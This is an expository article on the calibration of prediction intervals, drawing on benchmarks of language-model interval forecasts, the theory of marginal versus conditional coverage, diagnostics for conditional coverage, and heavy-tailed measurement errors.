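Leban and colleagues found that in 72% of the misses, the interval was centred acceptably but was too narrow. Half of these intervals would have needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to reach the truth. In another 27% of the misses, the estimate itself was too far off, and the median interval would have needed to be 7.1 times as wide. The models differed mainly in how narrow their intervals were. Among the acceptably centred misses, the median interval from GLM 5.3 would have needed to be 1.8 times as wide, compared with six to eight times for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B.

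"Centred acceptably" is a generous description. On one task from the hard exam, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, a seventh of the true effect, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and described the effect as essentially null. The benchmark still counts this estimate as acceptable because it divides errors by one plus a scale for the task, which makes an error on a small effect look small. The relative error here is 0.09, and the limit is 0.25. For someone deciding whether the effect exists, the interval was in the wrong place as well as too narrow. It would have had to be 3.4 times as wide to include the truth. All eight leading models missed on this task in all three runs.

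Results from the same task suggest why so many intervals are too narrow. Some variables in the tables are measured with noise, and their true values are given for only a small share of the rows. The noise weakened the apparent relationship, and the agents computed a narrow interval around the weakened value. They nearly always used a bootstrap or a textbook standard error. As the agents usually apply them, neither method captures an error that would be the same in every sample, such as bias from noisy measurements or from the wrong form of adjustment. Successful attempts used the same methods about as often, so the choice of method doesn't distinguish them from the misses. On the noisier data, though, the intervals that contained the truth were wider.

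Coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% under the most severe measurement error. The 79% figure is based on little data, because there were only 15 misses on clean data. At 79% coverage, that implies about 72 intervals, which is the number twelve models produce in three runs on two tasks. The 29% figure is based on many more intervals, because more than half of the data tasks on the hard exam have severe measurement error. In a separate experiment, Leban and colleagues varied the measurement noise within the same scenes and confirmed that the noisier versions are harder. The intervals again contained the truth too rarely.

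### Changes at a simulated call centre

The best results for current models come from *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026). Siddiqui works at Afterflow Inc., which published the benchmark. The benchmark simulates the customer call centres of 14 fictional banks. A language model forecasts how changes such as cutting two staff or adding an AI voice agent would affect five outcomes, including waiting time and the share of callers who hang up, and gives an 80% interval for each effect. Each run produces 30 to 40 intervals, and each of the ten models made 28 runs in late October 2026.

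The leading forecasters' intervals covered 80% to 100% of the simulated effects, so if anything they were too wide. GPT-6 Astra forecast best overall. Two weaker models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were overconfident, and their intervals often covered only 11% to 50% of the effects.

Good coverage did not mean that the leading models understood the call centres well, because a wide interval can contain the true value even when the central estimate is far off. Every model overstated certain effects. For example, the models expected a voice agent to raise the rate of repeat calls by about half a percentage point, but the simulated rise was 0.10 points.

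Some of the hits were also easy. In the simulator, staff cost depends only on how many people are on duty and what they earn. Offering callbacks or adding a voice agent changes neither, so the effect on staff cost is zero, and any interval that includes zero is a hit. A model can infer the zero effect from a description of the change. Siddiqui and Perera do not report coverage by outcome, so it is unclear how much such cases raised the totals, and others cannot check because the simulator is private.

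The paper also reports tests of 12 models on 33 real changes at organisations, such as software teams adopting AI coding assistants. Models with higher coverage in the simulation tended to have higher coverage on the real changes, with a correlation of 0.78. This is some evidence about which models to prefer, but it doesn't show whether their 80% intervals contained 80% of the real effects, because all the models could have covered far less and still kept the same order. The paper gives no coverage figures for the real changes.

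### Why results differ between tasks

The table compares the hit counts. Its last column is the actual miss rate divided by the stated one, so 1 means the two rates match and higher numbers mean overconfidence.

| Study | Task | Stated level | Coverage | Actual ÷ stated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Contest estimates | 99% | 65% on average | 35 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9%–44% | 11–18 |
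| Qin and Andriushchenko | News forecasts | 90% | 61.5%–79.1% | 2.1–3.9 |
| Leban and colleagues | Causal effects | 95% | 39% overall | 12 |
| Siddiqui and Perera | Simulated changes, leading models | 80% | 80%–100% | 0–1 |
| Siddiqui and Perera | Simulated changes, two weaker models | 80% | often 11%–50% | 2.5–4.5 |

The stated level explains part of the pattern. If a model's intervals contain 75% of outcomes, the model is slightly overconfident at a stated level of 80%, but at a stated level of 99% it misses 25 times as often as it should. Tests at 95% and 99% are therefore harsher than those at 80% and 90%, and none of the current models in the table was tested at 99%.

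The same model's intervals can do well on one task and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals covered about 43% of population statistics, while its 90% intervals, which should cover less, covered 65% to 73% of news outcomes. GPT-6 Astra led the forecasts for the simulated banks, where the best models' 80% intervals covered at least 80% of effects, but its 95% intervals in *CausalDS* covered 46%. A model's good score on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about its intervals on another.

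One likely reason is that the uncertainty is easier to see in some tasks than in others. The forecasts for the simulated banks come with 26 weeks of management reports, and published research gives plausible ranges for many of the effects. A cautious model can use these to work out a reasonable interval width. In the hardest *CausalDS* tasks, the largest error is a bias that the usual calculation leaves out, so the output looks precise whether or not the bias is there. An agent given data and statistical software can then produce an interval that is narrow because it doesn't account for the bias.

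The wording may also contribute to the shortfall, since a request for a "confidence interval" is more ambiguous than one for a "prediction interval". Asking models the same questions using both terms would be an easy way to measure this effect, but none of these studies did so.

### Time-series models and people

Time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of past measurements to forecast series they have never seen, seem to do better than language models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Adler and colleagues tested five of them against two other forecasting models. The foundation models were consistently better calibrated and not systematically over- or underconfident. One advantage they have over chatbots is that developers usually train them to output quantiles or whole distributions, so training penalizes spreads that are too wide or too narrow. Another is that the history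 of a series shows directly how much it tends to vary.

People also tend to give intervals that are too narrow, as most of the language models do. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure of, and about 43% of the true values fell outside. GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals missed the true value 36% of the time, but the questions were different, so the two figures don't show whether the students or the model were better calibrated.

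Experience does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from senior finance executives in the United States over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. The forecasts all cover the same few years of one market, so a single unexpected crash could make hundreds of the intervals miss.

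## Can intervals be right 95% of the time overall and wrong for the cases that matter?

A system can cover 95% of cases overall and still fail badly on some kinds of case. Suppose its intervals contain the outcome every time in nine-tenths of cases, and only half the time in the remaining tenth. Its coverage is then

$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%$$

At the hospital, the difficult tenth might be the five weeks of the year when flu peaks. The intervals would miss on half the days in those weeks, yet coverage for the whole year would still be the stated 95%.

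With 95% coverage overall, misses make up 5% of all cases, and they could all fall in one group. A group that makes up a share δ of the cases can therefore have coverage as low as 1 − 0.05/δ, or zero if δ is 5% or less:

| Group's share of all cases | Lowest possible coverage in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 0% |

Statisticians call coverage averaged over all cases marginal coverage, and coverage for a given kind of case conditional coverage. Write X for the inputs to a forecast, Y for the outcome, C(X) for the interval and 1 − α for the nominal level. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define the two guarantees as

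$$\text{marginal:}\quad P\{Y \in C(X)\} \ge 1-\alpha$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for almost every } x$$

Marginal coverage averages over all the cases that might arrive, while conditional coverage holds the inputs fixed. "The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference" gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. With marginal coverage of 95%, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as such patients are rare enough that the ranges are still right 95% of the time overall.

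Gaps between groups also appear in ordinary data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied conformal prediction to 4,601 email messages, some of them spam. The method gave each message a set of plausible labels instead of an interval, and he set it to leave out the true label 5% of the time. Over eight random splits of the data, it left out the true label for 5.75% of test messages on average, but for 3.64% of genuine email and 9.06% of spam. The error rate was also higher for messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than for messages with many (2.86%).

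### One width for every case

Giving every interval the same width can easily cause this problem. In an example from Sluijterman and colleagues, a model has learned the true relationship almost perfectly, but the noise is larger for some inputs than for others. The model assumes a single noise level, which is right on average. Its 68% intervals are therefore too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others, but they contain 65% of the observations overall, so checking overall coverage would hardly reveal the problem.

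The hospital's figures above could arise in the same way. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 patients on ordinary days and 30 in the flu weeks. An interval of about 20 patients either way would contain almost every outcome on ordinary days and about half of them in the flu weeks. Correct 95% intervals would extend 10 patients either way on ordinary days and 59 in the flu weeks. Basic conformal prediction also uses one width throughout, because it calculates the width from the model's past errors on all kinds of cases together.

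Making intervals as narrow as possible can make coverage more uneven. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider two independent standard normal quantities, X and Y. Since X carries no information about Y, the sensible 90% interval for Y is always ±1.645. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the (X, Y) pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. Intervals for Y read off this disc cover 97% of outcomes when X is 0 and 56% when X is 2. The disc's area is kept small partly by leaving out rare values of X, so in about 3% of cases X falls beyond its edge and there is no interval at all.

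### A forecaster who is always biased

Gneiting and colleagues give an example in which every forecast is biased, yet central intervals at every level have the right coverage. It uses the simulation described earlier, where each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "unfocused forecaster" knows μ but tosses a coin each day. The forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted up by 1 on heads or down by 1 on tails. Each day's forecast is therefore centred half a unit too high or too low.

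To see why the coverage is right, take μ = 0, since any other value just moves everything along. Let Φ(x) be the probability that the outcome falls below x. The forecast probabilities of falling below x are

$$F_{\text{high}}(x) = \tfrac12\Phi(x) + \tfrac12\Phi(x-1), \qquad F_{\text{low}}(x) = \tfrac12\Phi(x) + \tfrac12\Phi(x+1)$$

1. The two forecasts have the same shape, one unit apart, so F_low(x − 1) = F_high(x). If the high forecast puts its quantile for some probability p at x, the low forecast puts its own at x − 1.
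2. The true probabilities of falling below those two points are Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1).
3. Each forecast occurs half the time, so in the long run the outcome falls below the stated quantile with probability ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1). That is F_high(x), which is p.

So every quantile, and every interval between two quantiles, is right on average. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example to separate this property from a stronger one, auto-calibration, which the unfocused forecaster lacks. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever it forecasts a particular distribution, outcomes follow that distribution.

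On a high day, the forecaster's 95% interval runs from about −1.68 to 2.68. The outcome falls below it 4.6% of the time and above it 0.4% of the time, so the interval still has the correct 95% hit rate. Splitting the record into high and low days would therefore reveal the problem only if misses above and below the interval were counted separately. The difference matters to a manager who staffs up to the upper bound and expects outcomes to exceed it 2.5% of the time, because they exceed it 0.4% of the time on high days and 4.6% on low days.

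In a second example, which Gneiting and colleagues take from Hamill, the average coverage does hide differences between forecasters. A head forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a variance of 1.69 when the true variance is 1. By the same kind of calculation, the students' 95% intervals cover 92.1%, 92.1% and 98.9% of outcomes. The average is 94.4%, and a tester would need about 9,600 cases to distinguish it from 95% with 80% power.

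### Why a guarantee for every input is impossible

The natural remedy is to demand correct coverage for every input. Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, and Vovk built on their ideas to prove a version of the same result. The result has three conditions:

- The guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of inputs and outcomes.
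- It must hold with a finite amount of data.
- The inputs must be continuous, or more exactly, any single input value must have zero probability of occurring.

Under these conditions, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input must give prediction sets of infinite length at least 95% of the time, so their expected length is infinite. This minimum of 95% cannot be raised, because a useless method can satisfy the guarantee exactly by ignoring the data, answering "any number at all" with probability 95%, and giving no interval otherwise.

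The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that in the first, the method gives finite intervals more than 5% of the time for some range of inputs. Within that range, we can choose a neighbourhood so small that the training data will almost certainly contain nothing from it. With 10,000 past cases, a neighbourhood that holds one case in 100 million is small enough, since the chance that any of the past cases falls inside it is at most 1 in 10,000. The second world is identical except inside the neighbourhood, where outcomes are spread evenly over an enormous range. The two worlds almost always produce the same training data, so the method gives the same finite intervals in both. In the second world, nearly all of those intervals miss, so coverage in the neighbourhood falls below 95%, which contradicts the guarantee because it must hold in every world.

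The argument applies only to inputs that never repeat, such as an exact temperature or a patient's full medical history. Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that the training data then contain no other case with the same inputs, and so no direct information about how much outcomes vary there. If the only input is the day of the week, however, the hospital can collect data from many Mondays and set Monday's interval from those alone.

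The theorem does not show that any particular method has poor conditional coverage on real data. The second world in the proof is strange because outcomes become extremely unpredictable in only one tiny region. A forecaster can rule it out by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Under assumptions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman describe a method whose coverage approaches the nominal level at every input as the amount of data grows. How far to trust such intervals depends on how plausible the assumption is, and a flood, a new virus or a bank run can break it.

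### Groups of a minimum size

Coverage for every input may be more than anyone needs. A hospital might settle for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of its patients. Barber and colleagues show a crude way to achieve this, which is to use intervals that cover 99.5% of all cases. Only 0.5% of cases are then misses, so even if they all fall in a single group with a tenth of the cases, that group's miss rate is 5%.

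The crude method makes the intervals much wider. For normal errors of the same size everywhere, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. To protect every group that makes up 1% of cases, the hospital would need 99.95% intervals, which are 78% wider than 95% intervals. The increase is larger for outcomes with heavier tails.

The paper's main theorem is that, for continuous inputs, no method can achieve an essentially smaller average width if "every group" means every possible set of inputs. That includes sets nobody would think of as a group, such as unrelated patients picked out by their exact blood-test results. Because coverage must hold for so many sets, the impossibility argument applies again.

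Barber and colleagues then limit the collection of groups. They measure its richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For circles drawn on a plot of two inputs, this number is three. When the dimension is small compared with the number of held-out cases in the smallest protected group, Barber and colleagues can build intervals close to the best of their type. When the dimension exceeds about twice the number of data points, a slightly stricter version of the guarantee again requires intervals as wide as the crude method's. A patient mostly wants the interval to be right for similar patients, and groups of similar patients form a fairly simple collection.

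### Guarantees that are possible

The simplest achievable target is correct coverage in each of a short list of groups chosen in advance. The method sets each group's interval using past errors from that group alone. When Vovk did this for the spam data, the error rates became 5.10% for genuine email and 5.15% for spam. He advises having more than about 100 cases in each group. Newer methods can also handle a finite list of overlapping groups, such as women, smokers and people over 70.

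*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists a more general version of this target among the partial ways around the impossibility result. This version weights each case by its inputs and requires the weighted coverage to be right. For example, weights of 1 in winter and 0 in summer give coverage for winter, and weights that decrease gradually as cases become less similar to a particular patient give coverage for similar patients.

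Another option is to group cases by the width of their intervals. This is useful for people who use the forecasts, because they can see the width and may act less cautiously when an interval is narrow. If narrow intervals cover 85% of outcomes and wide ones 99%, the system's apparent confidence is misleading. The check is uninformative when all the intervals have the same width.

Lee and Ren propose a target that requires no list of groups to be right individually. The miss rate varies from one neighbourhood of inputs to another. An ordinary guarantee limits the average of these local rates to α, and theirs limits the square root of the average square to α. Squaring gives large local miss rates more weight, so it is harder for easy cases to compensate for hard ones. In the opening example, the tenth of cases with 50% coverage would no longer be allowed. If m is that group's miss rate, the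 new limit requires

$$0.1 \times m^2 \le 0.05^2$$

so m can be at most 16%. For 90% intervals, Lee and Ren calculate that coverage is at least 80% with probability at least 0.75. The corresponding bound from an ordinary guarantee is only 0.5.

Their method needs pairs of cases because a single hit or miss can't be used to estimate the square of a miss rate. It draws neighbourhoods at random, assigns two held-out cases to each, and estimates the square from how often the intervals miss both cases. It then picks a single cut-off that applies everywhere, so if the starting intervals all have the same width, they all widen by the same amount. At the hospital, the intervals would have to widen from 20 patients either way to about 42 to meet the limit, even on ordinary days, when 10 would be enough. The guarantee limits the damage in the flu weeks, but the intervals will be needlessly wide on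 ordinary days unless the model can identify which days are harder to predict.

*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes finite-sample results of this kind as mathematically less satisfying than the large-sample theory, though possibly very promising in practice. That seems fair, since each result protects against a certain kind of failure and someone has to choose which kind.

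### Training a classifier to find the misses

Even without a guarantee, a tester can look for failures in the results. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) label each test case as a hit or a miss and train a classifier to predict the label from the inputs. If coverage is 95% for every input, the inputs don't help predict the label, and the best prediction is a 95% chance of a hit for every case. If the classifier does better than that on cases it was not trained on, conditional coverage has failed for some inputs.

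The version of the test that they recommend needs the classifier only to decide whether coverage for a case is above or below the nominal level. It estimates the average distance between conditional coverage and that level. In the opening example, a perfect classifier would find nine-tenths of cases 5 points too high and one-tenth 45 points too low:

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 45 = 9 \text{ points}$$

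A weaker classifier detects less of any problem, so on average the result is a lower bound on the problem's size. A large value is evidence of a problem, but a value near zero may only mean that the classifier was poor or the data lacked the relevant input.

To avoid flagging patterns that are just chance, Braun and colleagues divide the test cases into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four. They compared the test with older diagnostics on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affects how much the outcomes vary. They made two sets of 90% intervals, one with constant width and one with perfect conditional coverage. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

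| Diagnostic | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from 90%, by classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average deviation from 90%, by cluster | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The true average deviations are 9.8 points and zero, so the classifier came close both times. The cluster methods group cases with similar inputs, but seven of the eight inputs are irrelevant here, so each cluster mixes easy and hard cases and the failure averages out again. The slab method searches for the worst slice through the input space. It found a bad slice even for the perfect intervals, and it still had trouble with 50,000 test cases.

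Grouping by interval width did not reveal the constant-width problem, as expected. Grouping by outcome made the perfect intervals look faulty. Extreme outcomes are the ones that fall outside an interval, so a group of them will have low coverage however good the forecasts are. The same effect may explain part of the fall in coverage for large quantities in *QuantSightBench*, which groups questions by their answers.

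On eight real datasets, where the true deviation is unknown, Braun and colleagues compared each method's result with the largest deviation any method found. The cluster approach recovered 34% of that deviation on average, and LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered 69%. A published coverage gap based on clusters may therefore be a serious underestimate. All of these tests used tables of numbers and categories. For a language model's forecasts, the classifier would have to work from the text of the question, which Braun and colleagues suggested but did not try.

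### Where confident errors collect

*FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a related method for finding regions in which a model is confident and wrong. The paper studies classifiers, which give a yes-or-no answer with a probability instead of an interval. It defines false confidence as a wrong answer to which the model gave a probability of at least 90%. The method ranks answers by the model's confidence, how typical the case is of the training data, whether similar cases agree with each other, and whether small changes to the inputs change the prediction. A reviewer would then check the top 20% of the ranking.

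On three of seven datasets, the best of the new rankings put far more of the confident errors in that top 20% than the best existing method did: 73% versus 11% on a dataset about incomes, 74% versus 21% on one about bank marketing, and 67% versus 31% on one from particle physics. A random 20% of cases would contain about 20% of the errors. On two of the other four datasets the gain was smaller, and on the last two the existing methods put more of the errors in the top 20%.

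These figures are weaker evidence about which kinds of case are dangerous than they seem. When Cenacchi and colleagues trained the ranking only on measures of the model's confidence, it caught 80% of the confident errors on the three datasets with the largest gains, compared with 72% for the full method. The definition of false confidence probably explains much of this. An answer with 89% confidence can't count as false confidence, and answers with nearly 100% confidence are seldom wrong, so the errors that count tend to fall just above 90%. A ranking that finds this band is useful for choosing what to review, but it doesn't identify a type of customer or particle that the model misjudges.

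### The cost of looking at subgroups

Testing coverage in a subgroup requires enough cases from that subgroup. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, notes that a national survey of 8,000 people, divided by sex and seven age bands, has fewer than 250 people in the smallest of its 14 cells. Detecting a doubled miss rate in a subgroup takes about 185 cases from it. If the subgroup is 3% of the population, a tester who samples at random needs about 6,000 cases in total to get that many. Few of the AI tests described so far are that large.

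A model can estimate results for a small group partly from data on other groups. In Kim's comparison, which estimated rates of media use, a model that did this with 100 respondents was about as accurate as separate estimates with 400. However, its intervals covered less than their nominal level at every sample size, and their coverage got worse as the sample grew. Using data from other groups makes the estimates less variable, but it can also pull the estimate for an unusual group towards the average, and testers are looking for the unusual groups.

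A search through many groups will find some that look bad by luck. A group of 100 cases with true coverage of 95% has about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or lower. With 20 separate groups of this size, the chance that at least one does so is 44%, and with 100 groups it is 94%. One remedy is a stricter threshold for each group, but this makes real failures harder to detect. Another is to search half of the test cases and check any suspicious group on the other half, but this leaves fewer cases for the check. A group that makes up a tenth of 1,000 test cases would have about 50. If its true coverage is 90%, we would expect five misses, but a group with true coverage of 95% would have five or more about one time in ten.

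## What does a 95% hit rate leave out about the size of the misses?

Coverage scores every miss as 0, whatever its size. On day 13 of the hospital's record, 187 patients arrived, 14 more than the interval's upper limit of 173. If a train crash had raised that day's arrivals to 400, the outcome would have been 227 above the limit, and coverage would still have been 19 out of 20.

The average cost of a forecaster's misses has two factors:

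$$\text{average cost per forecast} = \text{miss rate} \times \text{average cost of a miss}$$

Coverage measures only how often errors fall outside the interval, so *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) treats the size of the excess as a complementary measure that shows how severe the miscalibration is in the tails. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) also points out that once coverage reaches 100%, it gives no information about how large the mismatch is.

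### Two error distributions with the same coverage

Suppose a system assumes that its errors are normally distributed and reports its forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations as a 95% interval. Its standard deviation is correct, but the errors actually follow a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to have that standard deviation. A t distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal, but it has heavier tails, which means that extreme values are much more likely. The tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease, and with very many degrees of freedom the distribution is nearly normal.

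Four degrees of freedom is realistic for some data. Shaw (2011), in *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations*, uses it for investment returns, citing earlier research on the daily returns of major stock indices.

For this distribution, the probability that an error is within k standard deviations of zero is

$$\text{coverage}(k) = \frac{3w - w^3}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2+2}}$$

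With k = 1.96, w is 0.811 and coverage is 94.98%. A tester who only counted hits would need more than six million cases to distinguish this from 95% with 80% power. At other distances, the two distributions differ greatly:

| Distance from the forecast | Errors beyond it, normal | Errors beyond it, Student t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 23.0% | 0.7 |
| 1.96 standard deviations | 5.00% | 5.02% | 1.0 |
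| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.32% | 4.9 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.21% | 3,700 |

The hospital's intervals extend about 22.5 patients either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11.5. If the forecast errors were normally distributed, they would exceed 57 patients about once in 4,800 years. If they followed the t distribution, this would happen about every 16 months.

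The ordinary misses are larger too. For the t distribution, the average size of the errors beyond k is

$$\frac{2/(k^2+2)^{3/2}}{1-\text{coverage}(k)}$$

At k = 1.96, the average error among misses under the t model is 0.1417/0.0502, or 2.82 standard deviations, which is 0.86 beyond the bound. Under the normal model it is 2.34, which is 0.38 beyond the bound. At the hospital, those overshoots are about 10 patients and 4 patients. Shaw gives the same averages and warns that someone who looked casually at losses of this frequency might conclude that a normal model was adequate or even cautious. For a loss expected once in 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, the normal model gives 3.72 standard deviations and the t model gives 9.22.

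Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) make the same distinction in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. They contrast a quantile, which does not measure how large the losses beyond it are, with the average of those losses, which finance calls expected shortfall.

Widening the interval makes misses rarer but not necessarily smaller. For normal errors, the average overshoot falls from 0.38 standard deviations at a bound of 1.96 to 0.19 at a bound of 5. For the t distribution, it rises from 0.86 to 1.75. This is because, far from the centre, a t distribution behaves in nearly the same way as a Pareto distribution, a simple heavy-tailed distribution that statisticians often use for losses. Norton and colleagues note that the values of a Pareto variable beyond any threshold follow another Pareto distribution with the same shape. Their average is a fixed multiple of the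 threshold, so doubling the threshold doubles the average overshoot.

### How the cost of a miss changes the comparison

If every miss costs the same, the two systems in the example are equally good. If the cost depends on how far the outcome lies outside the interval, the system with t-distributed errors is worse, and the gap widens quickly as the cost becomes steeper:

| Cost of a miss | Average cost per forecast, Student t ÷ normal |
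|---|---|
| The same for every miss | 1.0 |
| Proportional to the overshoot | 2.3 |
| Proportional to its square | 8.0 |
| Proportional to its cube | 57 |

If the penalty is the fourth power of a miss's size, the average penalty under the t distribution is infinite. In practice, the average from a finite record would never settle as the record grew, because larger misses would keep pushing it up.

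These ratios depend on whether the penalty counts the part of the error inside the interval. If the penalty is the square of the whole error, the two systems have the same average penalty because they have the same variance, but the misses account for 47% of the total under the t distribution and 28% under the normal. If the penalty is the cube of the whole error, the average is 1.8 times as high under the t distribution as under the normal.

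For the hospital, harm plausibly rises faster than the number of patients above the bound, because staff and beds run out. Ten extra patients might mean overtime for a few nurses, while a hundred could mean that ambulances queue outside and patients wait hours for urgent treatment.

### Why the check passes despite heavy tails

The match at 1.96 standard deviations is also close for other degrees of freedom. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, calculated the coverage of ±1.96 standard deviations for t distributions with the same variance. It stays within about half a percentage point of 95% when the distribution has more than about 3 degrees of freedom. Coverage at 1 or 3 standard deviations changes much more with the shape of the distribution.

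The coverage rates match because the two distributions have equal variances. Rare, very large errors add a lot to the variance, so a distribution that has them must have smaller errors the rest of the time. Compared with the normal distribution, it has more errors close to zero, more very far out, and fewer in between. Its coverage is therefore higher than the normal's for narrow intervals and lower for wide ones, and the two happen to cross near 1.96 standard deviations.

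Pernot regards this as an advantage, and it is for his purpose, which was to check whether the uncertainties stated by machine-learning models were about the right size on average. The usual test divides each error by its stated standard deviation, squares the result and checks that the average is close to 1. However, a handful of extreme errors can dominate that average. His earlier paper, *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024), found that tests of this kind become unreliable with heavy tails, and suggested prediction intervals as the most promising alternative. Coverage at 95% is more stable because an extreme error counts as one miss, like any other.

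He applied the check to 33 datasets of predicted material properties, for which the developers had already corrected the stated uncertainties. He first set aside 10 datasets whose distributions were too heavy-tailed or had too many outliers for a reliable test. Eighteen of the remaining 23 passed at the 95% level. The other five had slightly too much coverage, though none exceeded 97%.

Coverage at 1 standard deviation was too high in all 33 datasets, against a target of 67%. Yet 18 of them passed at the 95% level, where coverage should also have been too high if the stated uncertainties were simply too large. Heavy-tailed errors explain both results, since a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has 77% coverage at 1 standard deviation and 95% at 1.96. Several of the fitted distributions support this explanation, with fewer than 6 degrees of freedom, while others were close to normal.

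So the property that makes the check reliable for Pernot's question also makes it uninformative about extreme errors. His first step screens out the heaviest tails, but its threshold corresponds to about 3 degrees of freedom, so the distribution in the worked example would usually pass.

Below 3 degrees of freedom, the count can make a system look underconfident even when its worst misses are far larger than normal errors would produce. In Shaw's table, with 2.25 degrees of freedom and the same variance, an interval of ±2 standard deviations covers 98% of outcomes, more than the 95% a tester would expect. But the worst one in 10,000 losses would average 28.5 standard deviations, compared with about 4 for normal errors.

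### Heavy tails in 41,000 scientific measurements

Heavy tails are common in carefully measured data. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, including the effects of medical treatments, the properties of particles and atomic nuclei, and samples that several laboratories analysed. He included a quantity only if at least five independent measurements of it had clearly stated uncertainties.

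The true values of most of these quantities are unknown, so he compared the measurements with each other. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}$$

If the errors are normal and the uncertainties are correct, z should be below 2 for about 95% of pairs, and above 5 for fewer than one pair in a million. The results were very different:

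| Field | Pairs with z below 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Degrees of freedom of fitted t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Particle physics | 84% | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 84% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 78% | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 65% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Normal distribution | 95.4% | 0.00006% | – |

Coverage at 2 standard uncertainties was 65% to 84%, which is low enough to reveal a problem but gives a poor idea of its scale. Disagreements beyond 2 standard uncertainties were about 3 to 8 times as frequent as the normal distribution predicts, while those beyond 5 were roughly 35,000 to 210,000 times as frequent. Bailey describes the excess as up to five orders of magnitude.

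Widening the intervals would correct the coverage without removing the tails. In medicine, 95% of pairs have a z below 3.5, so multiplying all the uncertainties by about 1.8 would bring coverage to 95%. About 0.3% of pairs would still disagree by more than 5.6 times the enlarged uncertainty. If the errors were normally distributed, about 2 in 100 million pairs would disagree by that much.

Some of the pairs are not fully independent, because laboratories share methods and researchers know earlier results. Bailey argues that this can't explain the heavy tails, because shared errors usually make measurements agree more closely, and even perfectly opposed errors could change z only by a factor of about 1.4. Bailey (2016), in the preprint of *Not Normal*, also rules out two other simple explanations. Understating every uncertainty by the same factor would produce a wider normal distribution,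 not a heavy-tailed one. And if errors were normal, selective publication would produce a single false result at 5 standard deviations only if journals rejected millions of studies.

Mistakes and unnoticed effects are a better explanation for large misses. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31. The error was about 170,000 times the stated uncertainty, but a tester counting hits would record one miss. Experienced laboratories also make large errors. In 1996, Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that differed from the accepted one by 50 standard uncertainties. It took eight years to trace the cause to an incorrect assumption about one component of the apparatus.

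Care does help in some cases. When leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, the fitted distribution had about 10 degrees of freedom, compared with about 2 for the same laboratories' chemical analyses, so its tails were much lighter.

Bailey studied human researchers, so his figures can't be applied directly to AI systems, but the causes are similar. The agents in *CausalDS* also calculated narrow intervals from noisy data without allowing for the bias, and such an interval can miss the true value by many times its own width.

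### When all the misses are on the harmful side

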